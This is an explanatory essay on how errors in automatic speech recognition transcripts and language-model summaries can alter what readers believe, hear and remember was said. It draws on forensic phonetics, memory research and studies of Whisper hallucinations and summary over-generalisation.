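# How fluent machine transcripts and summaries shape what people believe was said

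## What lies between a spoken remark and what a reader believes was said?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into written words. People use it to keep records of meetings, interviews and telephone calls, and some then have a language model, a program that generates text, shorten the transcript to a few lines. The linguist Harrington told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that several police forces in England and Wales were exploring ASR for body-worn video and emergency calls. Much of the text these tools produce is accurate, but some of the errors read as smoothly as the rest.

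Several fields, each with its own vocabulary, bear on how transcripts and summaries affect what people believe was said. Phoneticians study how a transcript alters what a listener hears in a recording, psychologists study how a later account alters what a witness remembers, and philosophers ask when it is reasonable to take somebody's word. All of them may be looking at the same outcome, a person who sincerely reports words that nobody spoke, but the causes differ and so do the remedies. Replaying the recording will correct a person who simply trusted the text if the audio is clear, but it may do nothing if the audio is poor and the text has already changed what the person hears.

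### From the remark to the page

In an invented example, two people are arguing about a repair bill. One says, "I didn't say I'd pay." The other answers, "Then who did?" The ASR transcript gets the answer right but turns the first speaker's denial into an admission, "I did say I'd pay."

Harrington warned the committee that an ASR system could make this type of error by missing a single word, turning "I did not do it" into "I did do it", which a reader would take for a confession. In Harrington's simplified account, these systems calculate the most probable sequence of words for a set of speech sounds. In quick speech, the end of "didn't" may be only a brief nasal sound before the "s" of "say", and the sentence is still grammatical if the system misses it. In a count of wrong words, this would be one error.

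The next stage is often a machine summary, in which a language model writes a shorter account of the source, meaning the original speech or a recording of it, against which somebody could check the account. From the faulty transcript, a model might produce "The speaker confirmed an earlier promise to pay." The reader no longer sees the words the claim is based on, or the reply "Then who did?", which makes little sense after an admission. A model could also produce the same sentence from a correct transcript by dropping the negative.

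Many people would call either mistake a hallucination, meaning content in machine output that has no basis in the source. Whether the "did" in the transcript counts as one depends on the definition. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, use the word for fluent text unrelated to the input speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, a collection of human-labeled speech recognition errors, told their annotators to mark only text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio and to keep phonetic errors separate. "Did" sounds much like "didn't", so by that rule the example is a phonetic error. The definition in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) covers significant changes of meaning as well as fabricated words, so it surely includes a reversed denial.

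The narrower usage is probably more helpful for finding faults in software, because it separates misrecognised words from invented sentences. For a reader, the kind of mistake matters less than whether it looks odd. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley expect errors to be hardest to spot when they sound like the original and make sense in context, as "did" does when it replaces "didn't".

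### Three readers

Suppose three people read the transcript. The participant heard the remark in the room. The listener was somewhere else but can replay the recording. The text-only reader has only the page. The same person can hold more than one of these positions, or move from one to another. A detective who conducts an interview and later plays the tape is both participant and listener, and anyone who reads the summary of a missed meeting is a text-only reader until they play the recording.

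An accurate transcript helps all three. It can remind the participant of a detail. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) note in *The history of an idea*, a review of research on misleading information and memory, that accurate information after an event can improve a person's report of it. An accurate transcript can also let the listener make out a recording that was unintelligible a minute earlier, which is why courts want transcripts of bad recordings. It gives the text-only reader their only access to the remark. A wrong transcript is hard to deal with because it works through the same processes, which cannot be switched off without losing the benefit.

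With "I did say I'd pay" on the page, the three readers are open to different effects.

| Reader | Changed hearing | Changed memory | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Only if the text appears during the conversation, as live captions do | Possible: the participant has a memory of the remark | Possible: the participant may trust the page over a sound memory |
| Listener | Possible, if the listener reads before or while playing the audio | Possible, for how the recording sounded on an earlier playing | Possible: the listener may never press play, or may doubt what they hear |
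| Text-only reader | Impossible: there is nothing to hear | Impossible for the remark, which this reader never heard | Possible, and the only one of the three effects open to this reader |

### Changed hearing

Priming is a change in what a listener hears, caused by words or context that come before or with the audio. In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser distinguishes contextual priming, in which background knowledge of a case helps a listener interpret poor audio, from textual priming, in which a transcript has that effect. Both follow from how people ordinarily understand speech. Harrington describes two kinds of information, "bottom-up" information from the sounds themselves and "top-down" information from what the listener already knows about the context. When the sounds are poor, the listener relies more on context.

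Whether a listener notices an error in a transcript depends heavily on the quality of the recording. Suppose the transcript has "did" where the speaker said "didn't". If the end of the word is clear, the listener will probably notice the mismatch. If a chair scrapes over it, the listener may rely on the transcript and believe they heard "did", unaware that they guessed.

Fraser insists that priming is different from bias. It affects everyone, and listeners are neither aware of it nor able to control it by willpower. Withholding the information is not enough either, because the audio may stay unintelligible without any help. Fraser gives the example of the comedian Peter Kay, who plays a pop song with the lyric "just let me state for the record" and suggests to the audience that it goes "just let me staple the vicar". The audience hears the suggested words and laughs because they know the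 singer didn't sing them. The suggestion has changed what they hear, although they don't accept it as correct. The opposite is just as easy to imagine. A listener might hear "didn't" on the tape, suppose that the software caught something a human ear missed, and copy the software's "did" into a report.

To detect a change in what a listener hears, an investigator needs to know what the listener heard before seeing the text. Listening cold, which means hearing a recording with no transcript and no information about its content, provides this baseline. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) began with this step when they tested how people heard a disputed stretch of a telephone call. Participants first reported whether they heard any words there, wrote down what they heard and rated their confidence. The researchers then suggested a wording and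 asked them to listen again.

If the listener in the invented case writes "didn't" before reading the transcript and "did" afterward, the transcript might have changed only the answer, not what the listener hears. The wording of the question matters. Fraser and Kinoshita asked people whether they thought the speaker "might have said" the suggested phrase, and a person who trusted the suggestion without hearing it could reasonably say yes. A cleaner test would remove the reason to trust the transcript by telling the listener that it is wrong, then replay the recording and ask only what it sounds like. If it still sounds like "did", as the lyric still sounds like the vicar, the transcript has changed what the listener hears.

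A listener's certainty is not reliable evidence of what was said. Fraser and Kinoshita object to the legal safeguards against bad transcripts because those safeguards rely on lawyers and judges feeling confident that they hear the words on the page, and a listener primed by a bad transcript can feel confident too.

### Changed memory

A transcript read after a conversation may alter what a participant remembers being said. The misinformation effect is the drop in accuracy of people's reports of an event after they meet a misleading account of it. Some definitions go further. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (2005), for example, uses the term for an impairment in memory itself. Investigators can collect reports, but they can only infer memory impairment from them, and less accurate reports can have other explanations.

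Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, set out the competitors with an invented case of their own. Mike sees a robber leave a hardware store with a calculator and a hammer. Before the police arrive, another customer, Maria, tells Mike that the robber took a calculator and a screwdriver. The police ask Mike whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver, and Mike says it was a screwdriver. Four quite different histories could lie behind that answer. Carried over to the participant who now reports "I did say I'd pay", they are these:

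- The participant never took in whether the word was "did" or "didn't", and remembers the version on the page.
- The participant remembers "didn't" and also remembers the transcript, and thinks the machine more likely to be right.
- The participant took in neither the word nor the transcript's version of it, and guesses.
- The participant had a memory of "didn't", and the transcript altered, suppressed or impaired it.

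A participant who trusts the machine over a sound memory is deferring, and could still recall "didn't" if asked in the right way. A participant who never took in the word has no memory to damage but may acquire a new one. Whether a false memory has formed depends on source monitoring, which is working out where a remembered detail came from. A participant who knows that "did" came from the transcript can name it as the basis for the belief, but one who now remembers the speaker's voice saying "did" has acquired a memory of something that did not happen. Loftus and Hoffman argued that new memories of this kind deserve study in their own right, whether or not an older memory lies underneath. For testimony they seem right, since a court would hear the same sincere recollection in either case.

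People may also accept an account to avoid disagreeing, whatever the evidence. In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues give three reasons why a witness may repeat another witness's mistake: the witness does not want to disagree, thinks the other person is right, or has constructed a memory from what the other person said. Minutes that everybody else has approved could similarly pressure the participant to agree rather than reopen the question of the repair bill.

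Wright and colleagues recommend comparing what people say in public with what they say in private, and asking them about their answers. A participant who says "did" at the next meeting but "didn't" in a confidential note was avoiding a quarrel. One who says "did" in both places should be asked whether they remember hearing it or reading it, with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. Wright and colleagues caution that people who have to choose a source may name the original event even when they don't remember the detail from it.

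A note that the participant wrote before seeing the transcript would also help. If it contains "didn't", the participant took in the word, which rules out two of the four histories. An investigator can then tell the participant that the software got the line wrong. If the participant now reports "didn't", the memory had survived and the participant had been deferring to the transcript. If the participant still reports "did", a changed memory becomes the more likely explanation, though this isn't proof. Loftus and colleagues describe a "continued influence effect", in which people sometimes go on relying on details after learning that they are false.

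The listener's memory is open to the same distortion. Someone who heard "didn't" on the tape before reading the transcript, and then worked from the transcript for six months, may misremember what they heard. Unlike the participant, the listener can replay the tape.

### Deference

Deference is accepting an account because it seems authoritative, without any change in perception or memory. Someone who has only the text relies entirely on deference. This reader believes that the speaker admitted making a promise because it is written there. Philosophers have long argued about whether beliefs based on another person's word are justified.

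The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides views mainly into reductionist and non-reductionist. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think a report reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a report unless something indicates that it is false or likely to be false. Their standard cases involve one person telling another something, whereas someone who reads only the text gets the speaker's words through software that can garble them.

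On the non-reductionist view, a reader of "I did say I'd pay" may well be justified in falsely believing that the speaker said it, because a fluent, plausible line gives no sign of error. A reductionist would ask whether the reader had ever compared this software's output with recordings. Some reductionists would ask more specifically whether the software was reliable on this occasion. That question suits ASR because, as Harrington points out, its performance varies with the speaker and the recording. A good general record is therefore not enough to show that the software correctly transcribed a mumbled remark in a noisy room.

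Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that even when a machine is more reliable than its user, the user should treat its output as one reason to weigh among others. Lange rejects the view that the output should replace the user's own reasons, which holds that adding an inferior judgment to a better one only lowers the chance of being right. According to Lange, users should withhold or revisit their deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that plausibly did not factor into the output. The participant's memory of "didn't" is a reason of that last kind, and so is what the listener heard on a cold playing. Either could be wrong, but replacing it with the transcript would discard the best available evidence of an error.

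A reader who has only the text has less evidence to weigh. A careful reader of the full transcript might still notice that "Then who did?" is an odd reply to an admission, but a reader of the machine summary could not, because the summary omits the reply.

Lange asks when people should defer. The natural way to observe whether they have deferred is to keep the words the same and change what people believe about where the words came from. If a reader accepts "I did say I'd pay" under the heading "official transcript" but doubts it under "uncorrected software draft", the heading caused the difference.

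A reader who has only the text can also ask for the recording. If the audio is clear, listening to it should be enough to check the wording. If the audio is poor, the transcript has already primed the reader to hear what it says. Harrington therefore recommends that independent transcribers check transcripts without having seen the case information or any suggested wording.

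## Why do wrong machine transcripts and summaries read so well?

A speech recognition system chooses among possible sentences based partly on what the microphone picked up and partly on which sentences are common, so a wrong choice can still be good English.

### How the software chooses words

Traditional systems combine two estimates. One concerns the sound: if somebody had spoken these words, how likely is it that the recording would sound like this? The other concerns the words alone: how likely is anybody to produce this sequence at all? Bayes' rule joins them:

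P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of a sentence given the recording. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the recording, but that number is the same for every candidate sentence, so leaving it out doesn't change their order. The system outputs the candidate with the highest product.

In an example Harrington gives from experimental data, a speaker abandoned a word partway through and started again: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The ASR transcript has two well-formed sentences, "He does a cookie. He is cooking now," although the speaker never mentioned a cookie. Broken-off words are rare in the text that language models learn from, whereas "cookie" is an ordinary noun, sounds almost the same as the fragment and fits after "a".

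The weaker the sound, the more the second estimate matters. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", OpenAI's Whisper transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". To see how this can happen, take some invented numbers and suppose the wrong words are 1,000 times more probable as English. If the recording fits the true words 10,000 times better, the true words are ten times more probable overall. If noise, distance or an unfamiliar accent cuts that 10,000 to ten, the wrong words are a hundred times more probable overall.

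Most current systems do all this in one network, which estimates P(words | audio) directly. Many of them build the sentence piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of a word:

P(words | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

The network predicts each piece of text from the recording and the text so far. Where the recording carries little information, the prediction depends almost entirely on the preceding words, and the network in effect continues the sentence as a language model would. Each new piece, right or wrong, then becomes context for the next.

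Whisper learned language from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts. Several newer systems instead feed the sound into a language model already trained on written text. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) attributes hallucination in this newer design to a poor division of labour between the part that processes sound and the language model. If the first part leaves too much undecided, the language model fills in plausible wording that the recording does not fully support.

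Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, tested how much six systems depend on the sound of a particular word. They silenced the audio containing the word and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell. Depending on the system, the probability fell by half or less for 33 to 49% of the single words transcribed correctly. When the systems transcribed the silenced recordings, they still produced most of the words and phrases that depended only weakly on their own audio. Neighbouring sounds may hold traces of a missing word, so the researchers do not conclude that the systems supplied it from context alone, but a correct word in a transcript does not prove that the word was clearly audible in the recording.

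All the words in that group were correct to begin with, which is why developers want the language side. The language side doesn't always produce good English, either. Harrington also lists "Just post for keys for per yeah", where the speaker said "Just post the keys through, but yeah", and a noisy pub recording in which "onion bhaji" became "Nicki Minaj". Anyone tidying a transcript will probably fix lines like these first, so a tidied transcript may look more reliable than it is.

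### What the word error rate hides

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate. It adds up the substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

An error rate counts every error equally. The "not" missing from Harrington's "I did not do it" is one error in five words, or 20%. In a 2,000-word interview, the same error adds 0.05%, as much as a missing "well".

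Harrington and colleagues studied how transcription errors affected the meaning of interviews with 13 men aged 19 to 29, taken from a collection of Punjabi English recorded in Bradford and Leicester. They edited each file down to one voice and at most five minutes, then ran the files through CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper. The error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. They noted whether each substituted word made sense in context, whether it changed the meaning considerably and how much it sounded like the true word. In 32.4% of substitutions, the wrong word made sense but changed the meaning, the combination they consider potentially most harmful. Of these, 63.4% also sounded like the word the speaker had used.

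In a 2,000-word interview, the same proportions would give about 206 errors. About 40 would change the meaning and still make sense, and about 25 of those would also sound right. This is only a rough guide, because the sample was small (13 young men from two cities) and people interrupt each other in real police interviews. It also leaves out deletions, such as a lost "not".

An average error rate also hides differences between speakers. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine systems on sentences that Americans of different ethnic groups had read aloud, and all nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate system overall got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

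Some services have a language model correct the finished transcript, which can add errors that barely change the word error rate. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to correct its own transcripts without the recording. It introduced errors into 13 to 32% of the transcripts that had contained none, depending on the collection of recordings, compared with 1 to 3% when it also had the recording. In one medical dictation, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Yet the overall word error rate for the medical dictations did not measurably worsen, because the model also repaired other words and removed extra ones.

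In another case from the same experiment, the doctor had dictated "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the ASR system transcribed it as the non-word "oxyconosol". Correction without the audio changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. The word error rate stayed the same because the word was wrong both times, but a pharmacist who would query the non-word might well fill a prescription for the opioid. Some of the damage that Kudryavtsev and colleagues counted involved only spelling, and a second model that rarely edited anything did not show the same pattern, so the risk depends on how freely a model rewrites.

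### Clear recordings and poor ones

Loakes (2022), in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription…*, compared an eight-second greeting spoken into a phone with a 44-second recording of a band rehearsal. The rehearsal had instruments, overlapping voices and distant speakers, which made it similar to a covert police recording. The commercial program Descript got 88 to 96% of the greeting right, depending on how strictly one counts. It produced only three of the rehearsal's 116 words, and one of those was slightly wrong.

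Two years later, Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, ran the same recordings through eight systems, several in more than one version. Error rates on the greeting ranged from 0 to 18%. The lowest error rate on the rehearsal was 50%, from a June 2023 run of Whisper.

The newer systems' transcripts covered more of the rehearsal, but much of the added text was wrong. In March 2023 Whisper produced only 21 words, all correct. In one of the August runs, it transcribed the question "What about another big drum fill" as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Another system, Sonix, turned a question about hand signals into "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" A line like that could mislead a reader, particularly in a criminal case, whereas the three words from the old Descript were useless but could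 hardly have misled anybody.

Systems have improved a great deal since then. Ginjala and colleagues took clean recordings of people reading set sentences and damaged them in controlled ways. The word error rates for three of their systems were:

| System | Clean | Strong echo | 30% of the audio blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (no language model) | 32.1% | 35.0% | 58.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 36.8% |
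| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (built on a language model) | 4.7% | 5.0% | 33.9% |

With background noise as loud as the speech, Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of only 7.4% and Whisper 12.1%. The comparison with Wav2Vec2 is not quite fair, since developers had tuned that system on audiobooks alone, but a strong language component seems to help with echo and noise. That component can also make a transcript of a noisy recording look much like a transcript of a clean one. When the sound is missing altogether, even the best of the three systems gets a third of the words wrong.

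Real conversation is harder to transcribe than scripted sentences. In the tests by Sailor and colleagues, six systems had error rates of 2.7 to 5.0% on audiobooks and 7.8 to 18.3% on meetings, even though everyone in the meetings wore a headset microphone. Neither experiment combined noise, distance and overlapping voices as the band rehearsal did, so the low error rates for noisy speech are not a reliable guide to covert recordings.

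### Sentences that nobody spoke

A system can also add whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper in spring 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. To find invented text, the researchers transcribed each segment twice and checked by hand the passages that differed between the runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Both runs transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter." The first then continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second with text about dipping sticks of something in egg wash. Both additions read like a recipe, as one would expect from a system continuing a text about bread and butter.

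About 1.4% of the segments produced such hallucinations, and 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, an invented relationship or a false claim of authority. After a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller". Speakers with aphasia had a higher rate of hallucinations (1.7%) than the control group (1.2%), probably because they pause for longer, leaving the system no speech to transcribe. The true rate may have been higher, since the method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

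By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments that had triggered hallucinations still did so. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues took the problem to be specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test of the other systems, because the researchers had chosen the segments for having made Whisper hallucinate.

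Later evidence suggests otherwise. Barański and colleagues examined seven systems, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls and found hallucinations in all of them. Hallucinations affected 21 to 44% of the clips, depending on the system, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult clips, so these are not everyday rates. Most hallucinations were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". For most systems, though, a language model used as a judge rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severe distortions of meaning. Some hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%. The researchers also tried to detect hallucinations by how unnatural a language model rated the text, but this worked little better than chance.

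Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained several later systems on its transcripts, which could pass on its faults. Its tendency to invent text is clearest when a clip contains no speech and the correct transcript is empty. In an experiment cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips, often phrases typical of subtitles.

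Some newer assistants respond to speech directly, without transcribing it first. According to *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026), when the recording is poor they may infer a plausible but wrong question and answer it confidently. The user then gets a fluent answer but no transcript to check for the mistake.

### How a summary can mislead

A language model that summarises a transcript works only from its words and has to leave most of them out. It can mislead without inventing anything. Suppose an argument over a repair bill lasted twenty minutes and was mostly about shoddy work. A summary that mentions only the bill omits the reason for the dispute. One that opens with the bill and gives the shoddy work half a line changes the emphasis, though every statement in it may be true. If one speaker said "I couldn't pay in March", the summary "The speaker cannot pay for repairs" over-generalises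 by turning a remark about one month into a lasting condition.

The best evidence on over-generalisation comes from summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

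- It applied a result to a whole category of people or things, without a limit such as "many" or "75%".
- It put a result in the present tense, as though it held beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

One trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. That sentence is easier to read because it leaves out the doses, the time limit and the placebo.

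Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in the expert ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

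Asking for accuracy mostly made matters worse. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The summaries of the same abstracts compared as follows:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers adjust models according to what human raters prefer, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. They did not test this explanation. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when a model's "temperature" setting, which controls how random its wording is, was zero than when it was 0.7.

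These percentages probably overstate how many summaries would seriously mislead someone. A summary could be counted for a change of tense alone, and few readers would object to "coffee does not increase" in place of "coffee did not increase". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had made the broader claims, not whether the claims were true. But a record of what somebody said should be judged by whether they said it, and there the difference between "couldn't" and "cannot" may be important.

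The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude models already differed little from the originals, so the fault is avoidable. But *Generics in science communication* (2026), which examined how laypeople, scientists and newer language models interpret unquantified claims, warns that chatbots may still summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who made them would accept.

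### When transcript errors reach the summary

A summary can hide the signs of a bad transcript. *SAUCE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring summaries of conversations, follows a Spanish telephone call through transcription, translation into English and summary. In the call, a man named Carlos did not receive assistance. Translation errors alone changed this to Carlos not receiving attention. With transcription errors added, the summary described Carlos as showing a lack of interest. The errors shifted the fault from the people who failed to help Carlos to Carlos himself, in a sentence that gives readers no reason to doubt it.

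Perhaps more often, the detail just disappears. The same research found that language models given a damaged transcript tended to produce general statements that were accurate but left out the particulars. A reader could easily assume that the summary is vague because the conversation was, rather than because the transcript was poor.

A summariser can sometimes make up for errors in a transcript. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing speech from distant microphones, notes that language models can compensate for some mistakes in wording and in who said what, and that an office meeting may not need a perfect transcript. Context is enough to repair a garbled common phrase, but it helps less with a price or a surname because the wrong version often makes as much sense as the right one. In *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation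 of how well AI systems understand meetings, the main speech recognition errors were in names, numbers and dates, and technical terms. Giving the system background documents such as member lists, slides and agendas accounted for almost all of the improvement in recalling numbers.

A more capable language model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested models on transcripts of spoken questions, where a single wrong character could change the meaning of a question. Some models answered better than others, but transcript errors reduced accuracy by about the same amount for all of them. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt changed the share of exactly correct answers by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points. Letting a model work from the audio recovered part of the lost accuracy.

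Errors about who spoke are just as hard to see. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes software that joined one person's short remark to the next person's longer one and credited both to a single speaker. The summariser also sometimes completed an unfinished sentence from context, or described several people's views so generally that their differences disappeared. In the quarrel over the repair bill, such software could credit "I didn't say I'd pay" and "Then who did?" to one person, and a summary could turn them into "The speakers discussed who had agreed to pay."

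## How can reading words change what a listener hears?

Anyone who plays a recording to check a doubtful line in the transcript has already read that line, and knowing which words to expect makes speech easier to understand, sometimes much easier. In *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, Higham, Neil and Bernstein muffled spoken words until they sounded like somebody talking into a pillow. Students identified 12% of the muffled words when a clear but unrelated word came first, and 57% when the first word was related, as "reflect" is to "mirror".

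A listener who hears a muffled "long" may be unable to choose between "long", "strong" and "wrong", or may think of no word at all. A hint helps in both cases, and a transcript is a very strong hint because it gives the exact word.

### How sound and expectation combine

Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2018), in *Commentary on "Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models"*, use Bayes' rule to describe how people recognize words, the same rule that traditional speech recognition software uses. In their account, a word's prior, its probability before the listener hears the sound, depends on how common the word is. A transcript can raise the prior of a particular word.

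Suppose a man on a noisy recording says, "I'll meet him on Friday." All the numbers here are invented. The sound fits "meet" at 0.5 and "beat" at 0.4, so it favours the true word only slightly. People talk about meeting each other far more often than about beating each other, so the listener starts with a prior of 0.05 for "beat" and 0.95 for "meet". The probability of "beat" is then:

(0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

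Now the listener reads a transcript that has "beat", and the prior for that word rises to 0.6.

| Recording | Transcript | Fit with "meet" | Fit with "beat" | Prior for "beat" | Probability of "beat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Noisy | "beat" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Clear | "beat" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | under 2% |

On the noisy recording, "beat" is now the more probable word, even though the sound alone still favors the other word. The same transcript has almost no effect on the clear recording. A more cautious listener, whose prior rose only to 0.3, would still give "beat" a probability of about 26% on the noisy recording, six times the starting figure.

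Text most strongly affects what a listener hears when the audio is poor, which is also when transcription software is most likely to get the words wrong.

### Distorted speech that becomes clear

Psychologists study these effects with speech damaged in a controlled way. In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), listeners heard an utterance reduced to three pure tones that followed the changing frequencies of the original voice. They could identify the words, though the tones sounded nothing like a person. People who don't know what they are listening to usually hear several whistles at once. According to *Rapid Enhancement of Subcortical Neural Responses to Sine-Wave Speech*, such listeners don't recognize the tones as speech, but they can understand the same tones well after a little instruction or training.

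Another method, noise-vocoding, divides speech into frequency bands, or channels, and replaces the sound in each with noise that rises and falls in loudness as the voice did. Words are unintelligible with one channel and perfectly clear with sixteen. Davis and colleagues found in 2005 that people learn to understand vocoded speech faster when they know what was said. *Perceptual learning of noise vocoded words* (Hervais-Adelman, Davis and colleagues, 2008) found that listeners improved more if they heard the clear version of a word before the distorted one rather than after it.

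Those experiments concerned learning over many trials. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013) tested how text immediately affects the clarity of a single spoken word. Nineteen adults heard 360 one-syllable words, degraded by vocoding with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 channels, and rated the clarity of each from 1 to 8. Shortly before or after each word began, they saw the same word in writing, a different word or a row of x's.

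Matching text made the speech seem clearer than the row of x's did, even when the speech was unintelligible or perfectly clear on its own. The gain was largest for speech of intermediate clarity. However, text affects what people hear only if the sound retains some feature of speech. Sohoglu and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Frost, Repp and Katz in which print influenced listeners when the sound kept only the loudness pattern of the speech, but not when it was plain white noise.

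The wrong word instead made the speech seem less clear. This effect grew as the sound got better and was not significant with one channel. A completely different word in a transcript may therefore alert the listener to the error by making a fairly good recording sound worse. On a very bad recording, even that sign may be missing.

Listeners find it harder to notice that a written word is wrong when it is nearly right. In another experiment, Sohoglu and colleagues showed some listeners a word that differed from the spoken one by a single consonant, such as "pie" for "tie" or "list" for "lisp". The listeners rated clarity as before, then judged whether the written and spoken words were the same. With two channels, speech seemed about as clear after the similar word as after the correct one. With two or four channels, listeners judged the similar word to be the same as the spoken one more than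 half the time. They still did so about half the time with eight channels, even though people in a pilot test could identify 68% of the words at that level without text.

This is a problem for anyone checking an ASR transcript, because many of its wrong words sound like the right ones. But the experiment used isolated words. In a conversation, the rest of the sentence might expose the mistake or make the wrong word more believable.

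Sohoglu and colleagues also varied when the text appeared, from 1.6 seconds before the spoken word began to 1.6 seconds after. Text that came before the word had the same effect however early it appeared. Beyond about 120 milliseconds after the word began, the later the text appeared, the weaker its effect. Live captions usually trail the speaker by more than that, so they should have less effect on what people hear than a transcript read before listening.

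### Does the text change hearing or only the answer?

All these findings rest on what listeners reported, and text can change what listeners report without changing what they hear. Psychologists call this response bias. To check for it, they measure whether text changes how well a listener can tell two sounds apart or only makes the listener more likely to give one of the answers.

Suppose a listener hears 100 noisy recordings of "beat" and 100 of "meet". Without a transcript, the listener answers "beat" to 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. With a transcript that always has "beat", the figures rise to 80 and 63. By the standard calculation, the listener tells the words apart as well as before and has only become more willing to answer "beat". Frost and colleagues found this kind of result when people read print while listening to speech, and some researchers concluded that text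 affects only how listeners decide what they heard.

That conclusion goes too far, because a listener who truly heard "beat" more often in both groups would produce the same figures. Sohoglu and colleagues cite modelling work showing that this method cannot distinguish the two explanations. The calculation with "meet" and "beat" cannot distinguish them either, because it gives the probability that results from combining sound and expectation, but not the stage at which the listener combines them.

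Researchers have argued for decades about the stage at which knowledge affects hearing, though they have mostly studied a listener's knowledge of words rather than the effect of printed text. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model* describes a typical effect. When a consonant is between "s" and "sh", people are more likely to call it "s" after "ki-", because "kiss" is a word and "kish" is not. One explanation is feedback, in which the brain's record of the word "kiss" alters how the brain processes the consonant. The other is that word knowledge doesn't alter early processing and only affects the listener's later decision about which consonant it was.

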